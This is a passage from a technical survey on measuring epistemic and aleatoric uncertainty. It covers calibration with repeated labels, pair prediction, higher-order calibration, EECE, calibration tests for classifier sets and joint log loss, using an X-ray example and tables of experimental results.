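*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports this kind of underconfidence in ensembles of neural networks that forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The averaged probabilities of the predicted class were too low, mostly in forecasts of up to five months. The paper links this bias to the calibration of the individual members, which again suggests that an ensemble's ECE depends heavily on how confident its members are.

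Even when an ensemble's average prediction is calibrated, the spread of its members' predictions can be misleading. For example, among inputs with an average prediction of 0.7, 80% might be positive where the members agree and 60% where they disagree. If the two groups are equally large, 70% are positive overall and the calibration error is zero, but the stated probability is wrong for both groups. *Can we trust our models?* found that methods with similar predictive performance differed substantially when evaluated on the spread as well as the average.

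## Measuring epistemic uncertainty with repeated labels

With one doctor's reading per scan, an evaluator can't tell the two piles of X-rays apart, but with two independent readings they can. Suppose each doctor records 1 for "cast" and 0 for "no cast". In the ambiguous pile, as Ahdritz and colleagues point out, the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally common. In the mix of clear cases, the doctors always agree, so only 00 and 11 occur. Among 1,000 scans from each pile, the evaluator can expect about 250 of the ambiguous scans and about 500 of the clear ones to be marked 11. The standard deviation of the first count is only about 14, so the evaluator could hardly confuse the two piles.

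### From pairs of labels to a variance

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be two labels for the same input, independent once the input is given. Both are 1 with probability Q × Q, so across a level set

$$P(Y_1=1,\,Y_2=1 \mid S) = \mathbb{E}[Q^2 \mid S]$$

Subtracting the square of the average C leaves the variance of the true probabilities, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty:

$$\text{Var}(Q \mid S) = P(Y_1=1,\,Y_2=1 \mid S) - C^2$$

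The table applies this to the two piles and to a third pile, in which half the scans have a true probability of 0.2 and half have 0.8.

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | P(11) − C² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scans ambiguous | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| Even mix of clear cases | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Even mix of 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 |

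Half the rate of disagreement (01 or 10) gives the aleatoric part, which is 0.25, 0 and 0.16 in the three piles. Two labels give very little information about any single scan, but the calculation needs only the average of Q² over many scans, not Q for each one.

Pairs also give the whole epistemic loss of a model, including its calibration loss. With one label, the squared error (S − Y)² mixes the error in the stated probability with the luck of the draw. Johnson and colleagues use the fact that the luck cancels if one multiplies the errors on two independent labels:

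$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(S-Y_1)(S-Y_2) \mid X\bigr] = (S-Q)^2$$

For a scan marked 0.5, the product is 0.25 when the doctors agree and −0.25 when they disagree. It averages 0 over the ambiguous scans and 0.25 over the clear ones. An evaluator with two labels per scan can therefore estimate the epistemic loss itself, whereas the search through a network's features described earlier gives only a lower bound on part of it.

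### Second-order calibration and pair prediction

Johnson and colleagues call a model that outputs both probabilities and variances *second-order calibrated* if the inputs can be grouped so that, for every input, the model outputs the mean and variance of the true probabilities in that input's group. With more than two classes, a covariance matrix replaces the variance. For the mixed X-rays, a second-order calibrated model would output a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25.

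The definition refers to true probabilities, which nobody observes. Their main theorem removes the difficulty by showing that second-order calibration is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of labels. Take a model that gives a probability to every possible pair, and suppose that each pair occurs as often as the model states. Then its probabilities for a single label, together with the covariances

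$$\hat\Sigma(y_1,y_2) = \hat p(y_1,y_2) - \hat p(y_1)\,\hat p(y_2)$$

are second-order calibrated. The converse also holds, since every second-order calibrated combination of probabilities and covariances corresponds to exactly one calibrated pair model.

In practice this means that a ten-class network gets a hundred outputs, one per pair, and trains with the usual log loss on inputs that carry two labels. Johnson and colleagues explain the result by comparing the model to a student who may peek at someone else's answer. A student who knows the material gains nothing by peeking. One can therefore read the variance from how much the model's probability for a label y rises once it has seen y as the first answer:

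$$\hat V(y) = \hat p(y)\,\bigl[\hat p(y \mid y) - \hat p(y)\bigr]$$

In the ambiguous pile, if one doctor says "cast", the probability that a second doctor also says "cast" stays at 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 × 0 = 0. Among the clear cases, that probability rises from 0.5 to 1, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A calibrated pair model also gives confidence intervals for the true probability. By Chebyshev's inequality, among inputs with predicted variance V, at most a fraction β have a true probability more than √(V/β) from the predicted one. If V is 0.0005, the true probability is within 0.1 of the prediction for at least 95% of those inputs. At the same 95% level, a V of 0.04 widens that distance to 0.89, so the interval excludes almost no probabilities.

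For yes-or-no labels, the model doesn't even need to be calibrated. Johnson and colleagues show how to take any model's probabilities and variances, however bad, and use held-out label pairs to compute how much to widen its intervals to make them valid. This method needs a lot of data, and their illustration used a million pairs.

### What happens when the model underfits

The usual second-order predictors do not learn from pairs of labels, and their spread depends on assumptions built into the model. In the one-dimensional test described earlier, Johnson and colleagues found that an ensemble was overconfident where it underfitted and that an evidential network was underconfident where it fitted well. The training set had 25,000 inputs with two labels each. Every method was trained on all 50,000 labels, but only the pair model used the information about which labels shared an input.

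A Gaussian process classifier, which starts from a prior distribution over smooth functions, was as confidently wrong as the ensemble where the true probability varied too rapidly to fit. The evidential network's reported variance depended heavily on the strength of one regularisation term, and no setting of that term produced high variance in the region the network underfitted. The pair model's variance tracked its actual squared error both in that region and where the true probability varied slowly. All the methods were close to calibrated in the ordinary sense, so ECE would not have revealed these failures.

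The Gaussian process result depends partly on the length scale. Johnson and colleagues chose one that made the mismatch easy to see, and a standard model-selection criterion would have favoured a better one. Even then, the reported variance was not a good indicator of where the model was wrong.

A harder test used CIFAR-10H, a relabelling of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by at least 50 people per image. The frequencies of those labels stand in for the true probabilities. The networks first trained on 50,000 other images with three labels each, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and Johnson and colleagues tested them on the other half. They computed a second-order version of ECE as follows:

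1. For each image and class, record the variance the model reports, and use the repeated labels to estimate the squared error of its probability.
2. Sort these records by reported variance into 100 bins of equal size.
3. In each bin, take the gap between the average reported variance and the average squared error.
4. Average the gaps over the bins, and multiply by the number of classes so that the result is a sum over classes.

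The baselines included an ensemble of eight networks, an evidential network, and two designs meant to estimate uncertainty with little computation. SNGP replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. An epinet is a small add-on network that takes a random input, so repeated runs give different probabilities. The "naive" baseline is an ordinary network with all its uncertainty treated as epistemic and p(1 − p) used as the variance.

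They also built a more difficult version of the task. Splitting each class at random into three subclasses added pure chance. Scrambling the central pixels of every image in the same fixed way added pure ignorance, because the scrambling is reversible and destroys no information. The averages over eight training runs were:

| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Second-order error | Reported variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task | Second-order error, harder task |
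|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.076 | 0.682 | 0.161 | 0.521 |
| Ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Evidential | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.387 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.112 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.163 | 0.089 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
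| Pairs, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.011 |

The ensemble's row is the clearest example of ECE missing a much worse fit. On the harder task, the ensemble's actual squared error nearly tripled, from 0.053 to 0.148, while its spread stayed at 0.014 and its ordinary calibration error (also summed over classes) stayed at 0.03.

Training on pairs reduced accuracy little, if at all. The pair-trained SNGP network classified 94.9% of images correctly, the same as the ordinary SNGP and the ensemble. But when an ordinary network was trained on pairs, its reported variance was still about a quarter too low on the standard task. Some variances were negative, which is impossible for a calibrated pair model, until Johnson and colleagues added a penalty for negative variances. When scrambling was the only change, the naive baseline did about as well as the ordinary pair network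 (0.051 against 0.056, in a single run), because nearly all the uncertainty was then epistemic.

Pair prediction also works when there are too many possible outputs to list in a table. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on questions about the digits of π, each with two independently drawn true statements as answers. The model had not learned the 2,506th digit. When the first answer for that digit was a statement that spelled out "seven", the probability that the second answer would be the same statement rose about elevenfold. For a calibrated model, the ratio of a statement's probability before it appears as the first answer to its probability afterward is at most 1, and the share of false statements is at most 1 minus the average ratio. The bound held for most of the range, but a few malformed sentences had ratios of 10,000 or more. Calibration over all possible pairs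 of sentences is evidently hard to achieve.

### More than two labels

Two labels per input reveal the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a level set, but not the shape of their distribution. Suppose half the scans in one pile have a true probability of 0.3 of needing a cast, and the other half have 0.7. In another pile, 84% of the scans have a probability of 0.5, 8% certainly need a cast and 8% certainly don't. Both piles have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04. Two doctors agree on 58% of the scans in either pile, and three doctors all agree on 37%. The piles differ slightly with four doctors, who are unanimous on 24.8% of the first and 26.5% of the second. The distinction might well matter to a hospital, because a better model could determine with certainty whether some patients in the second pile need a cast.

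Ahdritz and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A second-order predictor is *higher-order calibrated* if the distribution it gives for an input matches the distribution of true probabilities across that input's level set. For the second pile, a higher-order calibrated prediction would put 84% of its weight on 0.5 and 8% on each of 0 and 1.

This condition gives the split between chance and ignorance a definite meaning. Let G be any concave measure of uncertainty, such as entropy or p(1 − p), and let p̄ be the mean of the predicted distribution. Then

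$$\underbrace{G(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[G(p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{G(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}[G(p)]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Anyone can compute these terms for any ensemble, even if they don't correspond to anything real. Ahdritz and colleagues prove, without assumptions about the data, that if a predictor is higher-order calibrated, its aleatoric term equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty in the level set, and its epistemic term equals the average divergence of the true label distributions from their mean. They also prove a converse, that a predictor whose aleatoric term is correct for every concave G must be higher-order calibrated.

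No finite number of labels per input can verify this fully, so they define a sequence of weaker conditions. A model satisfies *k-th order calibration* if its predictions of how often each combination of k labels occurs in a level set match the observed frequencies. First-order calibration is ordinary calibration, and second-order calibration is the condition of Johnson and colleagues. An evaluator can check k-th order calibration with k labels per input.

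The ladder approaches higher-order calibration at a rate of 1/√k. More exactly, if a model's predictions for k labels are within ε of the truth, its full distribution is within

$$\varepsilon + \frac{K}{2\sqrt{k}}$$

of the truth, where K is the number of classes. The distance is the least average amount by which one must shift the predicted label distributions to turn them into the true ones, and it can be at most 2. With two classes and a perfect match on k labels, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes 100 labels per input. With ten classes it takes 2,500. These are worst cases, but they suggest that few datasets will ever support the full condition.

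Most uses don't need the full distribution of the true probabilities. Calibration at order k determines its first k moments, so for yes-or-no questions, two labels per input are enough to split uncertainty measured by p(1 − p) into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Entropy is not a polynomial, so splitting it more precisely requires more labels.

Ahdritz and colleagues also found a way to avoid retraining. They take an ordinary classifier, group inputs that receive similar predictions, and collect k labels for each input in a calibration set. The new prediction for a group is simply the collection of label frequencies observed in it. They tried this on CIFAR-10H with 100 groups, formed by predicted class and confidence, and measured how far the estimated aleatoric uncertainty, in entropy, lay from the average entropy of the human labels in the group:

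| Method | Average error in aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.308 |
| Epinet | 0.307 |
| 1 label per calibration image | 0.501 |
| 2 labels | 0.307 |
| 5 labels | 0.158 |
| 10 labels | 0.088 |
| 50 labels | 0.026 |

On these figures, two labels do no better than an ensemble, which seems to contradict the results of Johnson and colleagues. This is probably largely because the experiment estimates entropy by computing it from each image's few labels and then averaging over images. If two classes are equally likely for an image, two labels agree half the time and then have zero entropy, so the average is 0.5 bits, while the true entropy is 1 bit. Five labels give about 0.83 bits. The estimate is therefore too low for small k, even if the model predicts the pairs of labels perfectly. A variance computed from pairs does not have this bias.

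A second experiment used FER+, a dataset in which ten people labeled the emotion in each of about 36,000 photographs of faces. The same method reduced the error from 0.615 with one label to 0.349 with two, 0.139 with four and 0.041 with ten. Training a network directly on groups of labels gave larger errors (0.418 with two and 0.355 with four), but the comparison is not exact because that approach grouped the inputs differently. The error for ten labels is also somewhat too low, because the benchmark is itself the entropy of ten labels per face and has the same bias just described.

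### One error for the mean and the spread

An evaluator who wants a single number, as ECE is for ordinary calibration, can use the *second-order calibration error* of Ciosek and colleagues. It applies to yes-or-no problems and to any predictor that reports a mean m and a spread σ². Such a predictor implies a value for the average of Q², namely m² + σ². The error adds up the gaps in both averages:

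$$\text{CE}_2 = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Q \mid m,\sigma^2] - m\,\bigr| + \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Q^2 \mid m,\sigma^2] - (m^2+\sigma^2)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a model reports a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.04 for every X-ray, which implies an average Q² of 0.29.

| | All scans ambiguous | Even mix of clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average Q (model: 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average Q² (model: 0.29) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
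| Ordinary calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Second-order calibration error | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The model's epistemic uncertainty is slightly too high in the first case and far too low in the second. When the mean is right, as here, the total error equals the error in the spread. When the mean is wrong, its effect on the average Q² can cancel that of an error in the spread. For example, a model that predicts a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.14 for the clear cases implies an average Q² of 0.50, which is correct, although the spread should be 0.25. Its total error of 0.1 comes entirely from the mean. The two error terms are therefore worth checking separately, along with the spread itself.

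Estimating this error raises the same problem as ECE, since hardly any two inputs share exactly the same m and σ². Ciosek and colleagues show that without some further structure no estimator can be reliable for every possible dataset, however large the sample. Ahdritz and colleagues deal with this by using bins. Ciosek and colleagues instead add a little random noise to the model's outputs:

1. Shift m and σ² by independent draws from a bell-shaped distribution of width h, the hyperbolic secant, cut off so that m stays between 0 and 1 and σ² between 0 and 0.25.
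2. Fit a polynomial in the shifted m and σ² that predicts the first label, Y₁. This estimates the average of Q.
3. Fit another that predicts the product Y₁Y₂, which is 1 only if both labels are 1. This estimates the average of Q².
4. Average the gaps between the fitted values and those the shifted predictor reports.

The noise makes both averages vary so smoothly with m and σ² that low-degree polynomials approximate them extremely well. With n pairs and a fixed h, the estimate's expected error is of order (log n)^{3/2}/√n, so quadrupling the number of pairs roughly halves the error. No estimator can do better than order 1/√n. In a simulation with a five-network ensemble, a practical version of the estimator beat both binning and a kernel smoother at every sample size from 500 to 50,000.

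This advantage is limited because bins chosen in advance also give an error of order 1/√n, though they measure a coarser quantity. More importantly, the guarantee covers the predictor with noise added, so a hospital that wants it must deploy that version, which may give two identical scans slightly different probabilities. Ciosek and colleagues recommend the largest h that does not noticeably harm performance.

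### Correcting the spread

The same two fitted curves can correct a model's predictions. Ordinary Platt scaling fits a curve from a classifier's scores to corrected probabilities. In *second-order Platt scaling*, Ciosek and colleagues replace the reported mean with the fitted average of Q, and the reported spread with the fitted average of Q² minus the square of the new mean. The corrected predictor's second-order calibration error shrinks at the same rate as the estimation error.

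A test of the method on simulated data used an ensemble of 20 networks deliberately trained on only 24 examples. The ensemble's spread had a correlation of just 0.10 with the true variance. After a correction based on 20,000 pairs, the correlation rose to 0.74 and the second-order calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.04. This is a favourable case because the ensemble was so poor and there were so many pairs, but it shows that a weak signal in the spread can be enough for the correction to work.

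Another simulation shows why the size of the spread matters as well as its ranking. A clinic can refer borderline patients to a specialist panel at a cost of 0.06 each. Some patients are true toss-ups, and referring them loses money on average. Others belong to one of two hidden subtypes with true probabilities near 0.12 and 0.88, and referring them gains about 0.23 each. The raw spread was higher for this second group, so it ranked the patients correctly, but it was too small and implied a gain of only about 0.06. If the clinic required an expected gain above 0.06, it would have referred almost none of this group using the raw spread, but would have referred them using the corrected spread.

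Ciosek and colleagues also used real labels from 300 items, each labeled by 20 crowd workers. The task was to find items on which two new workers would disagree. When they audited the top 5% of items, second-order Platt scaling yielded 46.4 disagreements per 100 items. Correcting only the mean yielded 30.9, and perfect knowledge would have yielded 49.8. Although the labels were real, Ciosek and colleagues constructed the model's outputs so that neither the mean nor the second score carried any information without the other, which all but guarantees that simpler methods fail. How much the correction would help an ordinary ensemble on real data remains largely untested.

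### Where repeated labels fall short

Many outcomes happen only once. For example, no one can rerun five years of a patient's life to get a second label for whether the patient has a heart attack. Ahdritz and colleagues call the need for repeated labels the main limitation of their method, though they consider it inherent to the task. Repeated labels suit tasks in which people give the labels, or in which a small model learns to imitate a large one that can answer the same question many times. For outcomes that occur once, an evaluator has to use weaker checks. *Can we trust our models?* proposes checking whether predictions with the same mean and spread are right on average.

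Even when a second label is available, it may not be independent of the first. If the second doctor has read the first doctor's note, the two may agree on every ambiguous scan. The pairs are then all 00 or 11, and the formula counts uncertainty that comes entirely from chance as entirely epistemic. Weaker dependence also biases the estimate. If the doctors' readings of a given ambiguous scan have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because both trained at the same hospital, the estimated variance is 0.05 when it should be 0. Evaluators can reduce this bias by drawing annotators at random and hiding their answers from one another, but they cannot detect dependence from the pairs alone.

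The labels also record annotators' judgments, which may be wrong. If no doctor can see a fracture, they will all give the same wrong label. The probabilities depend on who the annotators are, too. Johnson and colleagues note that label noise differed somewhat between their two image collections, probably because different people labeled them at different times under different instructions. In these experiments, "aleatoric" uncertainty therefore means disagreement within a particular pool of annotators.

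A more basic limitation is that these guarantees all average over a level set. Suppose a model marks a group of scans 0.5, where half are ambiguous, with a true probability of 0.5, and the other half are an even mix of clear cases, with true probabilities of 0 and 1. The variance of the true probabilities is 0.125, and a model that reports this for every scan has a second-order calibration error of zero. But the squared difference between 0.5 and the true probability is 0 for each ambiguous scan and 0.25 for each clear one, so 0.125 is wrong for every scan. A model that gives every patient the mean and variance of the whole population is also perfectly second-order calibrated, but it doesn't help choose whom to refer. Ordinary calibration has the same weakness, and the remedy in both cases is to report a measure of how informative the predictions are, such as a proper scoring rule on the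 pairs.

Finally, the averages hold only for inputs like those that received the labels. In the one-dimensional test, the pair model was overconfident beyond the range of its training data, and Johnson and colleagues say that their method does not detect unfamiliar inputs. Ahdritz and colleagues list as an open question when to pay for a second label on the same input rather than a label for a new one. Labeling new inputs would improve the model but leave the source of its remaining uncertainty unknown.

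## Testing epistemic uncertainty with one label per input

When an outcome happens only once, evaluators can't collect repeated labels for it, so they have to use weaker checks. For example, if the predictions of an ensemble's members agree for some patients and disagree for others, an evaluator can test whether the average prediction is equally reliable for both groups.

### Grouping inputs by the whole output

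Hoarau's *Can we trust our models?* turns this check into a definition for yes-or-no problems. A second-order predictor is *epistemically calibrated* if, among all inputs with the same second-order output, the share of positive labels equals the mean of that output. For an ensemble, the second-order output is the full list of the members' probabilities. If three members give one group of patients 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and all give another group 0.7, then 70% of each group should be positive. Ordinary calibration of the mean pools the two groups and checks only whether 70% of the combined group is positive.

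The *expected epistemic calibration error* (EECE) estimates departures from this condition in five steps:

1. Treat the probabilities that the H members give an input as a point in H-dimensional space, and divide the space into bins, for example with a clustering algorithm.
2. In each bin, compute the share of positive labels, r, and the average probability given by each member, h.
3. Average the squared difference between r and h over the members.
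4. Subtract the average spread of the inputs in the bin, v, and take the absolute value.
5. Average the results over the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the inputs.

$$\text{EECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}(r_m - h_m)^2 - v_m\right|$$

The idea is that an ensemble's spread should equal its members' squared error. Algebra shows that this comparison does not test whether the spread has the right size.

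Take a bin so small that every input in it has the same output, with mean μ and spread v. For each member, r − h = (r − μ) + (μ − h). Squaring gives the cross term 2(r − μ)(μ − h), which averages to zero over the members because μ is their mean. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}(r-h)^2 = (r-\mu)^2 + v$$

Step 4 then subtracts v, and only (r − μ)² is left. Hoarau uses the same identity to prove that the two versions of the definition are equivalent. With enough data and small enough bins, EECE therefore approaches

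$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(Y=1 \mid \text{all members' outputs}) - \mu)^2\bigr]$$

This is the squared calibration gap of the mean prediction, with inputs grouped by the whole second-order output and not just by the mean.

The finer grouping reveals errors that ECE misses. In the earlier example, the ensemble's mean was always 0.7, but 80% of inputs were positive when the members agreed and 60% when they disagreed. The gap is 0.1 in each group, so EECE is 0.01. In such a case, the spread contains information about the label that the mean does not, and a developer could use it to correct the mean.

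But the size of the spread does not affect the error. Suppose a second ensemble has the same mean for every input but puts its members twice as far from it, so that 0.6 and 0.8 become 0.5 and 0.9. The variance is four times as large, but the same inputs still share an output, so r, μ and the error do not change. Any other invertible rescaling of the spread also leaves the error unchanged.

In the X-ray example, if one ensemble member gives every ambiguous scan 0 and the other gives every scan 1, each has a squared error of 0.25 against the observed frequency of 0.5. The spread is also 0.25, so EECE is zero, even though the correct spread for these scans is zero. EECE is zero for both ensembles on both piles of X-rays. It therefore tests a necessary but not sufficient condition for second-order calibration, which corresponds to the part of the second-order calibration error that concerns the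 mean.

Hoarau states one consequence as an impossibility theorem. If a predictor is epistemically calibrated, its spread adds no information about a single label beyond what the mean provides. The spread may still predict whether two labels for the same input would agree, but one label per input is not enough to test this.

### What the bins add

In practice the bins are never that small, so the spread no longer cancels exactly, and EECE can be positive when the mean is calibrated or zero when it isn't. Suppose two members predict 0.4 and 0.6 for one input and 0.6 and 0.4 for another, and both inputs fall in the same bin. Each member's average over the bin is 0.5, but the spread on each input is 0.01. If half the labels in the bin are positive, the mean is perfectly calibrated, but EECE is 0.01. If 60% are positive, the mean is off by 0.1, but EECE is zero.

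Hoarau could compare the estimate with the true value on simulated data, drawn from two overlapping clouds of points, one per class. With 10,000 test points, the estimate for an ensemble of networks was most accurate at around 200 bins. Bayesian logistic regression, whose straight decision boundary suits such data, was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did worst among the methods whose spread comes from a distribution over models. Its EECE fell from 0.07 with ten training points to about 0.007 with more than fifty, and rose almost tenfold as noise was added.

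The experiments on real images used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each dataset became ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "cat or not", and an autoencoder compressed the images so that simple methods could use them. On MNIST, the EECE of nearly every ensemble and Bayesian method rounded to 0.00, and only the random forest reached 0.01 to 0.02. The differences were larger on CIFAR-10. The table gives the range over the ten tasks. DropConnect is a variant of Monte Carlo dropout that switches off connections instead of units, and the Laplace method approximates a Bayesian neural network from one trained network.

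| Method | ECE | EECE |
|---|---|---|
| DropConnect | 0.01–0.03 | 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.01–0.02 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.01–0.04 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Laplace | 0.03–0.07 | 0.01 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.01–0.02, but 0.19 on "truck" | 0.00, but 0.24 on "truck" |
| Random forest | 0.01–0.04 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Likelihood-based method | 0.03–0.09 | 0.13–0.15 |

The random forest has about the same ECE as the ensemble of networks but a much higher EECE, which is the kind of difference EECE should reveal. I would not draw strong conclusions from it, though.

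A forest of 100 trees has outputs in a 100-dimensional space, and 100 bins are very few for such a space, so part of the forest's score may be due to the binning.

The likelihood-based method shows how large that effect can be. On MNIST it was at least 99% accurate and had an ECE of 0.01. Together, these limit the average squared calibration gap to about 0.03, yet its EECE was 0.14. The method has no ensemble members, so Hoarau generated artificial ones by drawing random probabilities around each prediction. If the draws are independent, they average out within a bin but the reported spread does not, so EECE mostly measures the spread. Hoarau included the method only as an illustration and expected it to do badly.

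Bayesian logistic regression has the second-highest average EECE among the ensemble and Bayesian methods on CIFAR-10. Almost all of that average comes from one class, "truck", where ECE was also very high. The other nine results round to zero. One failed fit therefore seems a likelier explanation than Hoarau's, which is that the method's decision boundaries are straight.

### Is any mixture of the members calibrated?

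Another approach treats an ensemble as a set of candidate models and asks whether the truth could lie among them. Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, consider every weighted average of the members,

$$p_\lambda(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \lambda_h\, p_h(x), \qquad \lambda_h \ge 0, \quad \sum_h \lambda_h = 1$$

and call the set calibrated if at least one choice of weights gives a calibrated classifier. Their test works as follows:

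1. Pick random weights and pretend that the resulting mixture is the truth. Draw artificial labels from it for a resampled set of inputs, and compute the mixture's ECE on those labels.
2. Repeat this 100 times to find out how large ECE gets by chance alone, and take a high percentile, such as the 95th, as the threshold.
3. Search for the weights that give the lowest ECE on the real labels.
4. If even this lowest value exceeds the threshold, conclude that no mixture is calibrated.

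In simulations with 100 inputs per dataset, the versions based on ECE mostly kept the false alarm rate below the chosen level. A version based on a kernel calibration error, which needs no bins, exceeded that level.

Mortier and colleagues then applied the test to ten combinations of dataset and network design, covering photographs, plants, bacteria and proteins. For top-class calibration, the test rejected the individual network in nine of the ten cases, but the ensemble of ten networks in only one. For class-wise calibration, it rejected the ensemble in six cases.

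The first result looks like good news for ensembles, but the mixtures that passed were often poor classifiers:

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single MobileNetV2 | 78.0% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, plain ensemble average | 83.3% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10, best-calibrated mixture | 76.4% | 1.5% |
| PlantCLEF2015, single VGG16 | 40.9% | 13.6% |
| PlantCLEF2015, plain ensemble average | 54.9% | 10.5% |
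| PlantCLEF2015, best-calibrated mixture | 47.1% | 2.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the best-calibrated mixture was less accurate than a single network. The search probably put most of the weight on a few members, which undoes much of the benefit of averaging. Passing the test therefore doesn't mean that the average prediction, which most people would use, is calibrated.

A wide set also passes the test more easily than a narrow one. If one member gives every X-ray 0 and the other gives every X-ray 1, their equal mixture gives 0.5, which is calibrated for both piles. Two members that both give 0.5 also pass. Mortier and colleagues acknowledge that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for the set to contain the truth, and add that the set should be as small as possible. Evaluators who report the test result without the size of the set reward ensembles whose members disagree.

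The test can also be too strict, because it uses the same weights for every input. Suppose 90% of patients at one hospital and 10% at another need a cast. One member predicts 0.9 and 0.5 for the two hospitals, and the other predicts 0.5 and 0.1. The true frequency lies within the members' range at both hospitals, but no fixed mixture matches both, because its two predictions are always 0.4 apart and the true frequencies are 0.8 apart. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, therefore let the weights depend on the input, so the mixture can follow one member at the first hospital and the other at the second.

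Letting the weights depend on the input makes a rejection more informative, because it is evidence against every mixture and not just those with fixed weights. But a pass becomes less informative, because a set can be valid and still useless. For example, if one member always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, input-dependent weights can produce any classifier, including the true probabilities.

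### Replacing confidence with entropy

Some measures use bins as ECE does but replace confidence with entropy, which depends on all the class probabilities. The *uncertainty calibration error* (UCE) sorts predictions into bins by entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and compares each bin's average entropy with its share of wrong predictions.

A model's error rate and scaled entropy generally differ. If a two-class model always has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, its error rate is 0.1 but its scaled entropy is 0.47, so UCE is 0.37 even though the model is perfectly calibrated. Thompson and Desai (2026), in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*, confirmed the problem on artificial predictions with 3 and 10 classes that were calibrated by design. As the sample grew from ten thousand to ten million, ECE shrank towards zero while UCE levelled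 off well above zero.

Their alternative, the *variation calibration error* (VCE), sorts each prediction's class probabilities from largest to smallest and records the rank of the true class. Within each bin, it compares the entropy of the average sorted probabilities with the entropy of the observed rank frequencies. If the average sorted prediction is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the true class should be the top choice 60% of the time, the second choice 30% and the third 10%. VCE went to zero on the artificial predictions, as it should. It reduces to ECE when confidence replaces entropy.

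Entropy does not depend on the order of the probabilities, which gives the entropy version a weakness that such a test cannot reveal. A two-class model that is always 80% confident but right only 20% of the time has predicted and observed entropies of 0.72, so its VCE is zero, while its ECE is 0.6. VCE therefore seems safe to use only alongside ECE.

Neither measure helps test epistemic uncertainty, because for an ensemble both normally use the entropy of the averaged probabilities. For the X-rays, VCE is zero and UCE is 0.5 in all four combinations of ensemble and pile.

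### Predicting several labels at once

The measures so far score one prediction at a time. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) instead scores the probability a model gives to a combination of labels. It compares a fair coin with a trick coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed, each with probability 0.5. Both coins have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. But over two tosses, the fair coin has four equally likely results, while the trick coin can only give two heads or two tails.

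A second-order predictor can express this difference. For inputs x₁ to x_τ, an ensemble's joint prediction is

$$\hat p(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p_h(y_t \mid x_t)$$

Each member multiplies its own probabilities, and only then does one average over the members. The *joint log loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labels that occur. For ten tosses, the expected losses in nats (units of the natural logarithm) are:

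| Joint prediction | Trick coin | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heads or ten tails, 50% each | 0.69 | infinite |
| Ten independent tosses at 50% | 6.93 | 6.93 |

The right prediction for the trick coin has a log loss of 0.69 on the first toss and zero on the other nine, since the first toss reveals which coin it is. Independent predictions have a loss of 0.69 on every toss. The loss in the remaining cell is infinite because a fair coin can produce a mix of heads and tails, to which the joint prediction gives probability zero. Joint log loss therefore penalises mistaking ignorance for chance, or the reverse.

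One label per input is enough to test epistemic uncertainty if the inputs are related. Suppose a model's training data included no patients with a certain type of implant, so it can't predict whether they need a cast. If either all of them need one or none do, the labels of ten such patients will all match, like ten tosses of the trick coin.

But joint log loss doesn't separate the two piles of X-rays. For a model that cannot tell the scans apart, ten scans from either pile are like ten tosses of a fair coin, so it does best to predict each one independently. Ensemble members that predict 0 or 1 have the right spread for the clear cases, but their joint prediction is that all ten scans need a cast or none does, which is badly wrong. Joint log loss measures how well a model predicts which of its errors would occur together, and the spread for a single input does not contain that information.

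### The Neural Testbed

The Neural Testbed generates artificial two-class problems from random neural networks, so the true probabilities are known. The inputs have two dimensions, and the training sets range from 1 to 1,000 examples. Osband and colleagues tuned seven methods and measured how much each one's log loss exceeded that of a predictor with the true probabilities, for single inputs and for groups of ten:

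| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Excess loss, one input | Excess loss, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
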